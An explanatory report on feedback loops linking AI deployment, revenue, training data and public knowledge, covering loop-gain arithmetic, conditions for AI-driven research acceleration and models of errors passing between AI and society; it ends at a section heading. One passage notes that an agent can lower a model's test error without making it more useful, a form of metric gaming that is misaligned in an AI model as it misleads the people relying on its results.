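# Modelling feedback loops between AI deployment, adoption and the information environment

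## What it means for a feedback loop to compound

In a feedback loop, a change in one quantity alters one or more others, which then alter the first again. Artificial intelligence (AI) is part of several such loops. Customers pay for AI systems, and developers spend part of the money on building better ones. People also publish pages written with AI, which become part of the text developers use to build later systems. The key question for any such loop is whether a change keeps growing as it goes round, settles at some larger size or fades.

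Deployment means releasing an AI system for people, firms or other software to use. Adoption is how many people or firms use AI, and for how much of what they do. A company can deploy a system in a day, but adoption spreads slowly and unevenly. The information environment is the stock of text, images and knowledge that people and AI systems draw on, and the channels that distribute them, such as search engines and social media.

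Writers on AI risk now treat feedback loops as a subject of their own. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) divides the risks that arise between AI and society into those that begin in social structures, those that begin in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. He puts loops in a separate class because the interaction is often the main danger, whichever side started it. In one of his examples, an AI system's outputs return to it as inputs, which reinforces earlier choices and narrows the range of later ones. The vocabulary is still unsettled, as Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) found in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. They gathered 144 articles on how recommendation systems and AI assistants affect their users, and different fields had different names for the same outcomes.

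### The main loops, link by link

In system dynamics, the discipline that models feedback loops, every link between two quantities has a sign. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) marks a link positive when the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and negative when it moves in the opposite direction. The sign of the whole loop is the product of the signs of its links. A positive loop is reinforcing, so a change in one quantity feeds back to increase that change, while a negative loop is balancing, so the change feeds back to counteract itself.

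| Loop | Links and their signs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | use → revenue (+) → computing power (+) → capability (+) → use (+) | reinforcing |
| Training data | use → AI text on the web (+) → AI text in training data (+) → capability (−) → use (+) | balancing |
| Human knowledge | use → human learning and writing (−) → material for later systems (+) → capability (+) → use (+) | balancing |
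| Publishers | use of AI answers → visits to publishers (−) → publishers' income (+) → new articles (+) → quality of AI answers (+) → use (+) | balancing |

Outside investment complicates the revenue loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that such investment pays for most of what AI laboratories spend, so budgets follow investors' expectations more than current sales. If investors respond directly to capability, a shorter loop forms in which capability attracts investment, which buys computing power, which raises capability, and this loop can run well ahead of use.

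The minus sign in the training-data loop rests on the assumption that developers train on unfiltered AI text and that this text makes later systems worse. Cunningham and colleagues assign a plus sign to a related path, in which economic growth from AI produces more data, which raises capability. Both effects could occur at once, for example if records of real work improve a system while machine-written web pages degrade it.

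There is some evidence for the first link in the human-knowledge loop. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, cite work by Burtch and colleagues (2024) reporting that AI reduces participation in online knowledge communities. This does not show whether the loss affects later AI systems. The publisher loop is best read as a chain of hypotheses: readers who get an answer from an AI system do not visit the site behind it, the site then earns less, and it publishes less for the AI system to draw on.

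Three of the four are balancing loops, but they restrain AI use by damaging the information environment. Each also shares links with a reinforcing loop. Errors in an AI system's output pass into web text, then into training data, then into the next system, and every link in that chain is positive. If using AI leads someone to learn less, they may come to need AI more, and the two negative links multiply to a positive. If publishers close, readers have fewer alternatives to an AI system. A loop's sign depends on all of its links, so a map that traces only some of them will often get the sign wrong.

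### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the movement into or out of it. The computing power in a company's data centres is a stock, and the chips it installs each month are a flow. Web text is also a stock, and newly published pages are a flow into it. Ford describes stocks as the memory of a system, since only flows can change them. Stopping the flow into a stock therefore does not remove what has already accumulated. If AI-written pages stopped appearing tomorrow, the ones already online would remain until somebody deleted them, and developers would still have to filter them out.

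A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. Money that a company earns this year buys chips that start running later, and a page written today reaches an AI system only after developers next collect data and train on it. Delays do the most harm in balancing loops. i2Insights' *Four core concepts for expanding a systems view to system dynamics* describes the pattern of overshoot and collapse, in which a reinforcing loop drives growth, a delayed balancing loop erodes what the growth depends on, and the correction comes too late. The publisher loop could in principle behave like this. AI answer services might gain users for years while publishers' finances worsened, before the decline in source material affected the answers.

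The dominant loop can also change over time. In Ford's account of S-shaped growth, a reinforcing loop dominates early and a balancing loop takes over as the quantity nears its maximum. The number of people who use AI must eventually follow such a curve, if only because the population is finite, but the amount of work they hand to AI can keep rising for longer.

### Loop gain and the multiplier

Signs give the direction of an effect but not its size, so modellers use elasticities to measure size. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with other inputs held fixed. If Y equals X raised to the power a, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is a. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, and where several loops run back to the same quantity, they add the products. If any elasticity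 in a loop is zero, that loop has zero strength, however large the other elasticities are.

Loop gain, written g, is the fraction of an initial change that returns after one trip round the loop. Suppose that some outside event raises AI use by one per cent. After one trip the loop adds g per cent, after a second trip g × g, after a third g × g × g, and so on. Call the total T. Everything after the initial one per cent is just g times the total, so

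T = 1 + gT, and therefore T = 1/(1 − g).

The multiplier is the ratio of the total change to the initial change. In an example with invented numbers, 1 per cent more use brings 0.6 per cent more revenue, 1 per cent more revenue brings 0.8 per cent more computing power, and 1 per cent more computing power improves capability enough to bring 0.5 per cent more use. The loop gain is the product of these effects, 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. An initial 1 per cent rise in use therefore adds 0.24 per cent on the first trip around the loop, about 0.058 per cent on the second and about 0.014 per cent on the third. The total rise is 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.32 per cent, and nearly all of the increase beyond the initial 1 per cent comes from the first two trips.

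A reinforcing loop can still settle. Ford defines positive feedback as a structure that produces exponential growth or collapse, which is correct when each unit of a stock generates more of it and nothing drains the stock. But a loop that returns 24 per cent of each change, a gain of 0.24, amplifies the original change by about a third and then stops. In a balancing loop the gain is negative and the multiplier is below 1, so a gain of −0.5 leaves two thirds of the original change.

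The formula gives the sum of the trips only when g lies between −1 and 1. At g = 1.5 it gives −2, which is meaningless as a forecast because the trips add up to no finite total. As g approaches 1, the multiplier rises steeply, from 2 at a gain of 0.5 to 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, so a small uncertainty about the gain becomes a large uncertainty about the outcome.

Other fields name these quantities inconsistently. The open textbook library LibreTexts, in its section on climate feedback, uses "feedback factor" for the returning fraction, f, and "gain" for the multiplier 1/(1 − f), as electrical engineers do. According to LibreTexts, some climate researchers define gain differently. A founding paper by Hansen and colleagues (1984) swaps the two terms, according to the climate-science site RealClimate. A "gain of 2" can therefore mean either a loop that doubles a change and then settles, or one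 that never settles.

### Why linked loops need a joint test

Most of the quantities in the table belong to more than one loop, and loops that look safe individually can be unsafe together. For example, suppose errors in AI output and errors in public text add to each other. In each round, using invented numbers again, each quantity keeps 0.7 of its own previous level and gains 0.4 of the other's. The matrix for this has rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7). Alone, either kind of error would shrink by 30 per cent a round towards zero.

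Together the two quantities grow. If both start at 1, each is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 after one round and 1.21 after two. The factor 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the single number that shows whether a set of linked loops grows or shrinks as a whole. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a mixture of the two quantities changes each round when the mixture keeps its proportions. Here, equal amounts of both are multiplied by 1.1 each round, and equal and opposite amounts are multiplied by 0.3. Any other starting point is a sum of these two mixtures, and its growth factor approaches 1.1 as the shrinking part dies away.

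Cross-links of only 0.4 can cause this because both quantities are stocks. If one error level rises by 1 and stays there, the other receives 0.4 every round and retains 0.7 of what it already has, so it eventually rises by 0.4/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.33. The return link has the same effect, so once the stocks have had time to fill, the gain around the loop is 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.78, which is well above 1.

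Early measurements can be misleading. If the whole disturbance is initially in AI output and none is in public text, the error in AI output starts at 1, falls to 0.70 and then 0.65, and rises to 0.68 and 0.74 over the next two rounds. It does not exceed its starting level until the eighth round. Anyone who stopped measuring after the second round would wrongly conclude that the disturbance was dying out.

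Bos and Bosi build a model of this kind. People exchange information in a network, take a share of it from AI, and check or forget some of the errors. Developers then retrain the AI on a mix of old data and the information now circulating. The model has many variables when the network is large, but Bos and Bosi prove that if differences between people die away, its long-run behaviour depends on only two quantities, the average error in society and the error in the AI.

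In an invented example, people take 30 per cent of their information from AI, resharing multiplies errors by 1.4, and checking removes 20 per cent of errors each round. Each round, society then carries over 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.784 of its own error and takes in 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the AI's. If the AI's error never changed, society's would settle at 0.24/(1 − 0.784), or 1.11 times the AI's error. Bos and Bosi compare this amplification to the Keynesian multiplier, in which one person's spending becomes the next person's income.

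Society's error settles above the AI's, so when developers retrain the AI, each round raises the AI's error, which in turn raises society's. If half of each new training set is old data, the dominant eigenvalue is about 1.016, so errors grow without limit but take more than forty rounds to double. Filtering out just over a tenth of the AI's error before it reaches people would make errors shrink instead. Changing the share of old data in this model would alter how fast errors grow or shrink, but not the threshold between growth and decline.

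The result comes from approximate equations that hold only while errors are small, so it can show that errors begin to grow, but not how large they eventually become. The retraining rule also assumes that no fresh, verified data is added, though a real developer could pay for some.

The same logic applies to organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several laboratories that use AI to do AI research and adopt one another's advances. The group may be self-amplifying even if no laboratory would be on its own, because each laboratory's improvements spread to the others and feed back to it. A regulator who tested each laboratory separately would miss this effect.

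### Two meanings of "above 1"

In a model of errors like the one by Bos and Bosi, the dominant eigenvalue is the ratio of a disturbance's size in one round to its size in the round before. The errors grow if this ratio is above 1 and disappear if it is below 1.

Models of technological growth also use a threshold of 1, but theirs separates a rising growth rate from a falling one. Cunningham and colleagues follow the stock of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. Their total elasticity is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the stock rises by one per cent, counting the effects of all loops. At exactly 1, flow and stock rise by the same percentage, so the growth rate stays constant. Above 1 the growth rate rises, and below 1 it falls, although the stock keeps growing.

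An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A stock starts at 1 and at first grows by 20 per cent a year, while no outside input rises.

| Total elasticity | Stock after five years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 13% a year |
| 1 | 2.72 | 20% a year |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 40% a year |

The stock doubles even at an elasticity of zero, where there is no feedback. Someone who interpreted the elasticity as in the error model would wrongly take 0.5 to mean that progress dies out. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a growing stock that the total elasticity must exceed 1.

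At 1.5, the stock in the formula reaches infinity in year ten. When the stock is AI capability, Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion. They use the term self-sustaining acceleration for the weaker case, in which the growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input grows. Either process can be temporary, because elasticities above 1 can fall as human researchers, computing power for experiments or good data become scarce.

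The multiplier reappears below the growth threshold. When research effort grows at a steady rate set outside the loop, progress in the same model settles at that rate times the direct return to effort, divided by 1 minus the feedback of the stock on itself. With a feedback of 0.5 and a direct return of 1 (both invented), effort that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains progress of 20 per cent, twice the rate without feedback. If effort stops growing, the rate of progress sinks towards zero. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) state the condition for crossing the threshold: growth becomes explosive if technological loops and the economic loop, in which higher output finances more research, together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

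Burtsev's model shows how the two readings fit together. He takes a capability that is already growing and asks what happens to a small extra improvement. His reproduction number is the feedback from that improvement divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the improvement fades, as an error would. Capability keeps growing in both cases. More staff or computing power makes it grow faster but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change the reproduction number.

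Delay does not move the threshold either, but it limits how fast a loop above the threshold can grow. In the limit of very fast research, the growth rate of the extra improvement is the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the length of the cycle. With an invented reproduction number of 1.2, that is about 18 per cent a year for a one-year cycle and about 36 per cent for a six-month cycle. A loop only just above the threshold grows more slowly still and is hard to tell from ordinary progress. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop through AI research below the growth threshold for now, but progress can still be fast as long as computing power and research staff keep expanding.

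## Growth models that run from use and revenue back to capability

Economists who model AI progress treat AI research much like any other industry. They write a production function for each quantity, a rule that gives the output from a set of inputs, and feed some of the outputs back in as inputs. AI systems feed back both by helping with the research that improves AI systems and by generating income that pays for chips, data and staff.

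### From a graph to a condition

Cunningham and colleagues draw their production functions as a graph, with an arrow from each input to its output and an elasticity on each arrow. They start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, the model makes new algorithmic improvements depend on research staff and on the algorithmic efficiency already reached. The arrow from existing efficiency forms a loop by itself, because efficiency affects its own growth. Past discoveries can make the next one easier or use up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity on this loop has been well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

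The next version adds AI capability. Better algorithms and more computing power for training make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find algorithmic improvements faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a self-enlarging workforce, in which AI systems add to the effective number of researchers, who then build better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues call this loop the core feedback loop. Its strength is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms multiplied by the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to capability. For self-sustaining acceleration, the total elasticity, which is the sum of this loop's strength and that of the older loop, must exceed 1.

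In a third version, capability raises output, which pays for data, experiments, and the computing power to train AI systems and run them as researchers. Output can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. The choice matters because chip prices rise substantially when a whole economy buys more chips, but not when one company does.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then has three parts. It uses six elasticities:

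| Symbol | Response of | To | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | algorithmic progress | algorithmic efficiency already reached | 0.5 |
| b | algorithmic progress | capability | 0.4 |
| c | capability | algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 |
| d | capability | training computing power and data together | 0.8 |
| e | algorithmic progress | research computing power | 0.6 |
| y | output | capability | 0.3 or 0.5 |

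Growth accelerates if

bc/(1 − a) + yd + yce/(1 − a) > 1.

Dividing by 1 − a allows for algorithms that build on earlier algorithms. It works like the multiplier 1/(1 − g) for loop gain, and with a at 0.5 it doubles whatever passes through algorithmic research. The invented values give these results:

| Part of the condition | y = 0.3 | y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Core research loop | 0.40 | 0.40 |
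| Output pays for training computing power and data | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Output pays for research computing power | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 0.82 | 1.10 |

The core loop is 0.4 in both columns, so measuring only how much AI helps with AI research would not distinguish an economy that accelerates from one that does not. The sum crosses 1 when y is about 0.43. The middle row does not involve better algorithms, so spending on chips and data could drive an acceleration by itself if output responded strongly enough to capability.

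This graph has no separate arrow for customers' use of AI. A more capable system raises output only once people and firms adopt it, so slow adoption appears as a low value of y. The formula also assumes that 1 per cent more output increases additions to computing power and additions to data by 1 per cent each.

### The general result

The three-part sum is a special case of a result by Davidson and colleagues. They model a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Their test uses a matrix of how much a 1 per cent increase in each stock raises the flow into every other stock. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In the invented example, the eigenvalue is about 0.91 when y is 0.3 and about 1.05 when y is 0.5. The corresponding sums, 0.82 and 1.10, fall on the same sides of 1, so they give the same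 results.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that growth would become explosive once AI performed 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, and that 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate of output. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold for explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware. In a separate simulation, where AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, modelled output becomes infinite within six years.

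The 13 per cent figure depends on a convenient choice of production function, Cobb–Douglas, in which more of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If the tasks left to humans limit output instead, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth tapers off. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI could offset them by taking over further tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades before its growth becomes explosive. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a poor warning threshold for a real economy, though it does show how little automation the feedback loops require for explosive growth without such bottlenecks.

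### What the calibration found

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the core loop. They combine human researchers, experiments and AI researchers into a single quantity, research effort, and split the loop into three factors: how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with capability, and how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score.

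For the first factor, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1, meaning that 1 per cent more effort eventually raises efficiency by 1 per cent. They get the third factor by comparing models in Epoch AI's data, where a doubling of training computing power goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points. They assume the same rise for a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

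At 4.5 points per doubling, one more ECI point requires about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, and therefore about 15 per cent more research effort. The threshold is therefore a gain in research productivity of about 15 per cent per point. A smaller gain would not generate enough extra research to keep the acceleration going.

The actual effect is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up when the earlier model was released and a fourfold speed-up when the later one was. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's own engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point.

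On these figures, the core loop has a strength of about 0.56, which is below the threshold. If it stayed at that strength, algorithmic efficiency would in the long run grow more than twice as fast as it would without help from AI, given the same growth in staff and computing power.

Both the 9 per cent estimate and the 15 per cent threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 per cent a point. But 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. If the effect had climbed steadily from zero, a hypothetical path, the latest point would be worth about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Changing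 only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate.

The calibration also omits the economic loops, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. Those loops would have to supply the missing 0.44. If they worked only through computing power for training, output would have to rise by about 7 per cent for every ECI point. GDP has not risen nearly that much per point, since AI's measured contribution to it is still small. A single AI company's revenue might rise that much, although some of a fast-growing company's growth has other causes.

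In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They have least confidence in the link from capability to the speed of algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a more dramatic conclusion about a different scenario, in which AI does all the work of AI development on a fixed supply of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates if the return to research exceeds 1. Forethought finds that it probably does, because AI software has improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that return at 1, so even a small revision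 to either growth rate would move it above or below that threshold.

### GATE, a simulation of the whole economy

A condition like the three-part sum shows only whether growth accelerates at a given moment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the path that growth then takes, using three modules that form a loop.

The AI development module converts investment into effective computing power, which is hardware capacity scaled up to account for better algorithms. The investment can go to chips, hardware research or software research. Software advances improve every existing chip, whereas hardware advances improve only new ones.

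The automation module converts effective computing power into work. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in the largest training run, from a starting level up to full automation. If, for illustration, new automation began at 10³⁰ operations and was complete at 10³⁶, a system trained with 10³³ operations could do half of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Within limits, developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting a system compute for longer on each task. Running more copies of a system adds "digital workers" to the tasks AI can already do.

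The macroeconomic module combines AI, human labour and ordinary capital to produce output. The economy consumes some of that output and invests the rest, partly in AI, which creates the feedback loop.

Each run of GATE produces paths over time for output growth, consumption, investment, the share of tasks AI performs, and the split of computing power between training and use. Users set the assumptions, including how much computing power full automation requires, so the results are projections conditional on them. Changing the computing requirement alone can produce very different economic projections.

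GATE models frictions in more detail than the three-part condition does. New chip factories take around two years to build and bring into production, so in GATE the cost of extra computing power rises steeply with the speed of expansion. With invented settings for Epoch AI's cost formula (an exponent of 3 and a cost parameter of 1), an economy that adds 10 per cent to its stock of chips in a year pays about 10 per cent above the base price, and one that doubles its stock pays about 2.3 times that base price. Chips also lose about 30 per cent of their capacity a year through failure and obsolescence, so much of each year's spending only replaces lost capacity.

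Other frictions apply much later. Hardware and software efficiency each have a ceiling, and progress slows as they approach it. The Earth can also shed only a limited amount of heat, so Epoch AI caps usable computing power at what the most efficient chips of the present type could deliver on 1 per cent of the solar energy the planet receives each year.

Epoch AI itself lists many of the model's weaknesses. The list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear as AI takes over the old ones. The model also omits technical progress outside AI. It omits data too, so heavy use of AI can neither improve nor degrade the material that later systems are trained on.

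A larger problem for studying revenue is that in GATE a single benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also foresees the future perfectly. No company has to win customers or persuade investors, so the model has a loop from output to investment but no revenue loop in the ordinary sense. Two optional settings relax the assumptions about the planner. In one, the planner undervalues research whose benefits spread to others, and in the other, the planner has to learn how much computing power automation takes. Epoch AI expects both to reduce investment.

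### Bottlenecks

Most arguments against a lasting acceleration depend on one of the elasticities falling. The usual reason given is that two inputs are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues consider limits on staff, data and experiments, as well as shortages of computing power for training and for running AI systems as researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which AI improves only one of two processes that a developer must run. Say each process uses 1 unit of computing power (an invented figure), for a total of 2. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 1.1, and overall efficiency rises by about 80 per cent. If AI makes the second process free of any computing, the total falls to 1, and overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall,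 unless AI began to improve the first process too. They call this a growth spurt, and think it very likely that AI's uneven abilities will cause some such spurts.

Computing power for training could also be a bottleneck because past algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones. If better algorithms help only at larger scale, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could keep discovering them and gain little. The counter-argument is that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because that was the scale they could work at. Under a lasting shortage of chips, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that improve small runs. The historical record cannot settle this, because computing power grew throughout.

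Human ability may be the scarcest complement. A common model multiplies the number of AI researchers by their quality, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this for AI research, where it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading researcher. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Greater efficiency then adds researchers only for tasks that AI can already do.

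Politics can also stop the supply of an input. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition ended in the first three months of 2026.

### Acceleration without wider economic effect

AI could speed up AI research dramatically while having little effect on the rest of the economy. To represent this, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability appears in the core loop, so the loop's gain can exceed 1 even if AI produces little economic value.

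One reason to take this seriously is that some work is much easier to check than other work. An AI system can test thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that run faster, because the result of each test is clear. Results in much of mathematics and programming are also easy to check. Most paid work does not provide such quick and certain feedback, and data about it may be harder to get. Computers also surpassed people at many well-defined optimisation problems long ago, without surpassing them at work in general.

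Broad capability also accelerates only if better algorithms continue to translate into it well enough. In a hypothetical case, the loops inside AI research have a total elasticity of 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens the link from algorithms to broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The corresponding figure for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, broad capability grows without accelerating.

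A narrow acceleration would be hard to detect from outside, because revenue and adoption might follow their usual trends while AI research inside a few companies moved much faster. It would also be more fragile than a broad one, because output would respond weakly to capability and the economic loops would add little. But it might not stay narrow, since a system searching for better benchmark scores could come across a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

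### The "lossy self-improvement" objection

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers build language models, accepts that AI now improves AI but doubts that the process will take off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that friction reduces the gain from each cycle.

One loss comes from the gap between what AI can optimise and what makes a model good. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set without making the model any more useful to users. Lambert puts over 90 per cent of the difficulty of later-stage training in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, where a gain on one measure easily damages another. The best researchers can make many ideas work together, and he does not expect that skill to emerge from optimising single measures. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, he is predicting a narrow acceleration at most.

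He also expects sharply diminishing returns from adding more agents. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four, only some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and few could think up 300 tasks a day. AI managers might remove that limit, but Lambert thinks they would soon run into it themselves, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He expects a third, smaller source of friction to be permanent, because large experiments cost so much that people will keep arguing over who gets the computing power, and AI systems will have to wait for the decision.

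Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. His forecast is compatible with a good deal of feedback and conflicts only with a loop above 1. ECI scores rise in a roughly straight line when effective computing power grows exponentially, so a core loop of 0.56 would produce steady gains on the index as long as its outside inputs kept growing at a steady rate.

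He offers no measurements of these losses, but an experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues report, fits his point about agents. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but returns fell much faster than with spending on human labour, and progress roughly levelled out after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem. They show the effect of spending more on the same agents, so it remains unclear how much further a more capable agent would get.

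## Models of AI output returning to the data AI learns from

In the growth models above, heavy use of AI does not spoil the data that developers train on. Four models from 2026 add that effect. In all four, AI output reaches people and then feeds back into AI, but the models differ in what people can do when AI gets worse, which matters as much as how quickly it degrades.

### When errors grow and when they fade

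The network model by Bos and Bosi, in which people pass on errors and developers retrain AI on what people then believe, has five quantities that the modeller sets:

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| α | how much resharing and ranking multiply errors that pass between people | 1.2 or 1.4 |
| μ | share of people's information that comes from AI | 0.3 |
| δ | share of errors that people remove each round by checking or forgetting | 0.2 |
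| κ | share of AI's error that a filter removes before it reaches people | 0 |
| γ | share of old data in each new training set | 0.5 |

Each round, society keeps part of its own average error, e, and takes in part of the AI's error, q:

new e = m × e + b × q,

where m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ). The first coefficient, m, covers errors that people get from one another and fail to remove. The second, b, covers errors that they get from AI, after filtering and checking. Retraining then moves the AI's error towards society's:

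new q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e.

To find the threshold, suppose both errors start at 1. After one round the AI's error is still 1, because γ and 1 − γ add up to 1, while society's error is m + b. If m + b is below 1, society's error has fallen, and the AI's error falls in the next round. All the coefficients are positive, so smaller errors in one round lead to smaller errors in the next, and both shrink towards zero. If m + b is above 1, both errors grow for the same reason.

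The retraining weight γ does not appear in this condition, so it changes only the speed. With α at 1.4, raising the share of old data from 50% to 90% increases the time errors take to double from about 43 rounds to about 94.

| α | μ | κ | m | b | m + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.672 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.784 | 0.240 | 1.024 |
| 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.216 | 1.000 |
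| 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.448 | 0.480 | 0.928 |

The first society absorbs its errors. The second, from the earlier worked example, needs a filter that removes just over a tenth of the AI's error to become stable. Surprisingly, doubling AI's share of people's information also makes the second society stable without a filter (last row).

### Why more AI use stabilises this model

The two coefficients sum to (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)]. Errors that pass between people are multiplied by α, while errors that come from AI are multiplied by at most 1, because the AI learns society's average error and returns it unchanged, or reduced if there is a filter. When people talk to one another less and consult AI more, they replace a channel that enlarges errors with one that does not. In the invented society with α at 1.4, errors would grow by 12 per cent a round without AI, since 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12.

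This is at odds with the main policy lesson that Bos and Bosi draw. They acknowledge that AI's share of information has no uniform effect on the dominant eigenvalue, but conclude that the minimum filter rises with AI's share wherever society would be stable without AI. Their formula does rise there, but it stays below zero, so the society needs no filter. With α at 1.2, for example, the minimum filter is −37 per cent when AI supplies 30 per cent of information and −28 per cent when it supplies 60 per cent. In the basic model, then, AI cannot destabilise a society that would be stable without it. Where a society does need a filter, as with α at 1.4, the requirement falls as AI's share rises and disappears once that share passes 37.5 per cent.

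A small change to the retraining rule reverses this result. Suppose training adds errors of its own, so that the AI's error tends towards 1.3 times society's (another invented figure). The stability condition becomes m + 1.3b < 1. With α at 1.2, the left-hand side is 0.96 without AI, 0.984 when AI supplies 30 per cent of information and 1.008 when it supplies 60 per cent, so enough AI use now makes a stable society unstable. In this model, the effect of AI use on stability therefore depends on whether AI passes on the errors in its training data or enlarges them.

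AI could also do harm by changing how much people check. In an extension of the model, Bos and Bosi let people set this level themselves. Checking is more worthwhile when a person's contacts also check, and less so when AI content is common and often wrong, so heavier AI use lowers δ. Suppose α is 1.2 and AI's share doubles to 60 per cent, cutting checking from 20 to 5 per cent. The sum then rises from 0.912 to 1.026. This danger is plausible, but Bos and Bosi build the drop in checking into the payoffs they assume, so confirming it would require evidence from real users.

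### What the linear equations leave out

In a linear model of this kind, errors eventually vanish or grow without limit, except exactly at the boundary between the two. Real errors cannot grow without limit. Bos and Bosi measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities a person assigns with the true ones, and this measure has a maximum whenever every possibility has a true probability above zero. Their equations also assume that beliefs are close to the truth, and that different people's errors are nearly unrelated or related in a fixed proportion. A collapse would break both assumptions, so the model cannot show whether growing errors later level off, or how large a reversal would be needed to undo the damage.

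The derivation starts from people who average one another's beliefs, and averaging cannot enlarge an error. When the amplification factor α is 1, m + b is always below 1. Bos and Bosi reasonably use larger values of α to represent resharing, ranking algorithms and viral spread, but they do not estimate α for any real network. Without an estimate, nobody can tell how close a real society is to the threshold.

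The shape of the network does not change the threshold, but errors last longer inside each group if people mostly listen to others like themselves. A regulator who wants to keep errors below some level for a set number of rounds may then need a stronger filter.

When a few sources have most of the influence, it also matters where the regulator filters. Suppose one of ten sources has 46 per cent of the long-run influence, the others have 6 per cent each, and the regulator can remove 10 per cent of AI error on average. Spreading the filtering evenly across the sources leaves the society with α = 1.4 exactly on the boundary, while applying it all to the most influential source lowers m + b to about 0.914. The calculation assumes that the AI's training data weights each source by its influence.

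### When producers choose whether to use AI

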